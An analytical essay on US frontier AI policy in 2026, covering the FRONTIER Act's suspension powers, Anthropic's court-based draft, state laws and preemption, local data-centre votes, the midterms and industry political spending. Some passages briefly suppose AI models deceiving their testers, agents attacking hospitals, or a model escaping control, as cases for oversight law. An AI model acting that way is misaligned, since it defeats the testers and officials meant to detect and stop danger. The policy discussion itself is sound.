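The two parties in Congress may be able to agree on AI. *Newsweek* scored every member on AI policy and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, who agree on little else, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Congress can also move faster than its reputation suggests. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that two representatives turned a discussion draft on frontier AI into a bill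 in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and that bill has not become law.

Lobbying is a more serious worry, because companies can influence a legislature out of public view. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI at which technology executives met senators, and the Senate never released a full record. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked him at the time to open the meetings, think the secrecy helped to defeat the bills, because neither the press nor the public understood what Congress was considering. That is hard to prove, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. But the secrecy does weaken the claim that the public decides through Congress, because voters can't punish a senator for a concession they never hear about. Companies also write their own proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier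 AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

Congress has few technical staff, partly because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It could rebuild that capacity, and Senator John Hickenlooper suggested in a letter a select committee on AI with the resources to keep up. Legislatures can also draw on outside experts. California's main frontier AI law grew out of an independent report by scholars the state had asked for guidance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

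Laws also date quickly, and legislators can deal with this by setting the goal and leaving the methods to others. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill that came out of the seven weeks for doing so. But he found that its computing threshold could date badly. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that number but not lower it. If the computing needed for the same abilities halved each year, a model that needs just over 10²⁶ operations today would need only an eighth as many after three years. The bill would not cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

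### Who could stop a model

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework, provide for independent audits, and allow fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that broke the rules. Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments before they introduced a bill, and they received a great many, mostly about the draft's treatment of state laws.

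The result was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced on 23 July. It would require most from the biggest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its safety practices are good enough. King points out that a startup that spent $10 billion on research before selling anything would escape this duty.

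The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. A company that ignored a final order for all 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation. Some developers could afford that, but wilful violation would also be a crime.

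A president would keep a lot of influence under this bill, because he can dismiss the secretary. But federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, and each order would have to include reasons and go to Congress. Under Justice Jackson's scheme, a president who bypassed that procedure would be in the weakest legal position. He might still claim some other ground, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

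The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model that nobody is supervising. The risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this means that the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away, so an eager secretary could stop a great many models. The bill allows such orders but never requires them. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary may then do nothing.

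The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines how much risk is acceptable. It treats a developer's precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone carries 80 million expected deaths. If the new system would prevent 6 million deaths a year, its benefits would outweigh that risk after 14 years, and the run could pass. Many voters would presumably be appalled. Congress may reasonably choose this standard, but it ought to debate it openly, and at present the standard is a definition on the second page of a bill. An organisation that the developer chooses and pays would judge each case. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement with banks before 2008 and gave top ratings to a lot of bad mortgage debt. The bill's main protection is that officials must revoke the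 licence of an organisation that loses its independence or approves models that turn out to be unsafe.

Anthropic wanted courts to decide whether the government could block a model. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The government would have to show the court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

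Requiring the government to go to court first has some advantages. A federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, so the company has good reason to want a judge between itself and the administration. Judges can also issue temporary orders within a day or so. But the government would have to prove its case before acting, often with evidence that only the developer has. That would be manageable if a swarm of agents were already attacking hospitals, but much harder if a model had only started to deceive its testers.

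The newest proposals come from a contest for the Senate leadership. Hickenlooper asked the candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could begin on their first day. He wants outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable, and he would consider a ban on recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied on 23 November that the American people, rather than a handful of technology leaders, should decide how AI develops. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee.

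| Proposal | Power to stop or correct a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Auditors check developers, who face fines | Draft; its frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The commerce secretary can suspend a model; courts review the order afterwards | Referred to two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A court can block a model at the government's request | Anthropic promised to revise it |
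| Hickenlooper's letter (November) | Congress itself might ban recursive self-improvement | A request to the candidates for majority leader |
| Van Hollen's plan (November) | Evaluators assess companies; developers are liable for harm | A candidate's promise |

Only Hickenlooper's possible ban is aimed directly at the pace of AI. The others would let someone stop or penalise a dangerous model without limiting how fast the industry as a whole moves. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

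### Whether states may go their own way

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI while Congress was still arguing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million and that the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The New York legislature had voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy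 Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before the law took its final form. Neither New York's law nor California's lets the state block a model.

Even these modest laws have met strong opposition in Washington. The dispute is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president can't cancel a state law by himself. The task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress has passed very little about AI.

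The June draft would have given the administration much of what it wanted. For three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought the freeze made it worse than nothing.

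The sponsors then narrowed it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. This won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, and Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

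Supporters of a single national standard argue that fifty sets of rules could duplicate or contradict each other. King worries that a developer might have to build separate products for different states. Supporters also question the legitimacy of state rules, because a company trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. A California law could then shape the models Texans use, though Texans did not elect California's legislature.

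Defenders of state laws reply that Congress might take years to pass anything and then pass something weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". With frontier AI, that is true only of strict laws. If California's reporting rules turn out to be pointless, developers will have wasted some money. But if a state attracts developers by leaving them alone and one of their models escapes, people in every state are in danger. This suggests that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft did the reverse by turning the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum. Companies would still face duplicate paperwork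 under a federal minimum, but they could avoid most conflicts between state laws by following the strictest rule.

### What voters decided about data centres

Some voters have acted without waiting for legislators. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that voters chose the more restrictive option in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua, Granville and several other Ohio towns banned all data centres, while Conneaut, Defiance and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Hickok and Rotenberg give a total of 46 out of 47, which apparently includes votes from earlier in the year.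 In April, for example, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts.

These results are lopsided partly because of how measures reach a ballot. Opponents of a data centre usually have to collect signatures, and they succeed where many of their neighbours agree with them, so the 47 votes are not a random sample of American towns. But officials also kept some measures off the ballot that might well have passed. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land, and that a judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not vote on a data centre's tax breaks. In Maine, the legislature passed a statewide moratorium and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according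 to MultiState.

Voters' reasons were mostly local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution, and Trapnell mentions water, noise and land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. These motives are separate from a view about how fast AI should advance. A Piqua resident who objects to the noise would vote for the ban even if models stopped improving, provided companies still needed new buildings to run the existing ones. Someone else might want AI to cure cancer as soon as possible and still oppose a data center in Piqua.

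Votes to ban data centres could still slow AI down, even though the voters never considered how fast it should develop. One ban moves a data centre to the next county, but hundreds of bans, or a few statewide ones, would make computing power scarcer and more expensive. This would be a clumsy way to slow AI, because it would delay a hospital's records system as much as a dangerous training run, and companies could still build abroad.

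### The midterms

The same day, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Democrats whose platforms included a hard line on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community.

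The 56% may be compatible with the polls in which AI ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone who cared only about her electricity bill would have said yes. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) observe in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Investors nevertheless seem to have expected the result to matter, since technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days that followed.

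Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "boosters" with a record of supporting faster AI adoption. This means little without knowing how many of the winners were boosters too. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had not affected any votes. The president's party also usually loses seats at midterms, and *Newsweek* lists Trump's approval, the cost of living and corruption among the main subjects of the campaign.

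The midterms showed clearly what voters think of having a data centre nearby, but their views on the pace of AI are very uncertain. Whatever Democratic voters intended, the results give the party control from January over which AI bills reach a vote, and the power to summon company heads to testify.

### What the companies spent

AI companies and investors tried hard to influence these elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It favours light national rules over state laws, and reported raising $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which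 supports candidates who want more AI regulation. Carson also helps lead that group, so one of the most prominent opponents of preemption is partly backed by an AI company.

These sums are large for a campaign but small for the industry, since a company with $50 billion a year in revenue takes in $125 million in less than a day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. South Carolina's Republican senator received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements made an issue of data centres.

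Political spending may have more influence when fewer people are watching. A group partly funded by Brockman campaigned against Alex Bores in his New York primary, which he might have lost anyway. A legislator who saw that happen may quietly drop a bill, an effect that wouldn't appear in election results.

### Putting the pace itself to a vote

American voters have not yet voted directly on how fast AI should advance. The Constitution does not provide for a national referendum, but MultiState counts 23 states where citizens can put measures on the ballot, and a vote in California would affect most of the leading developers. Campaigners there proposed a measure for the November ballot to create an independent AI safety commission, but it did not qualify, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

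Companies can shape initiatives too. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California measure on children's use of chatbots, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. They merged the two in January 2026. CalMatters (2026) reported that the combined version dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. The sponsors struck this deal before any voter saw it, though OpenAI may have had good reasons and a single measure would have confused voters less than two.

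AI could also make such campaigns much cheaper. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to draft initiatives, find sympathetic people to sign them and tailor a message to each voter. He values initiatives as a safety valve for public anger, but fears a stream of hasty votes without proper discussion. He would require labels on AI-generated material and independent audits of the algorithms that campaigns use.
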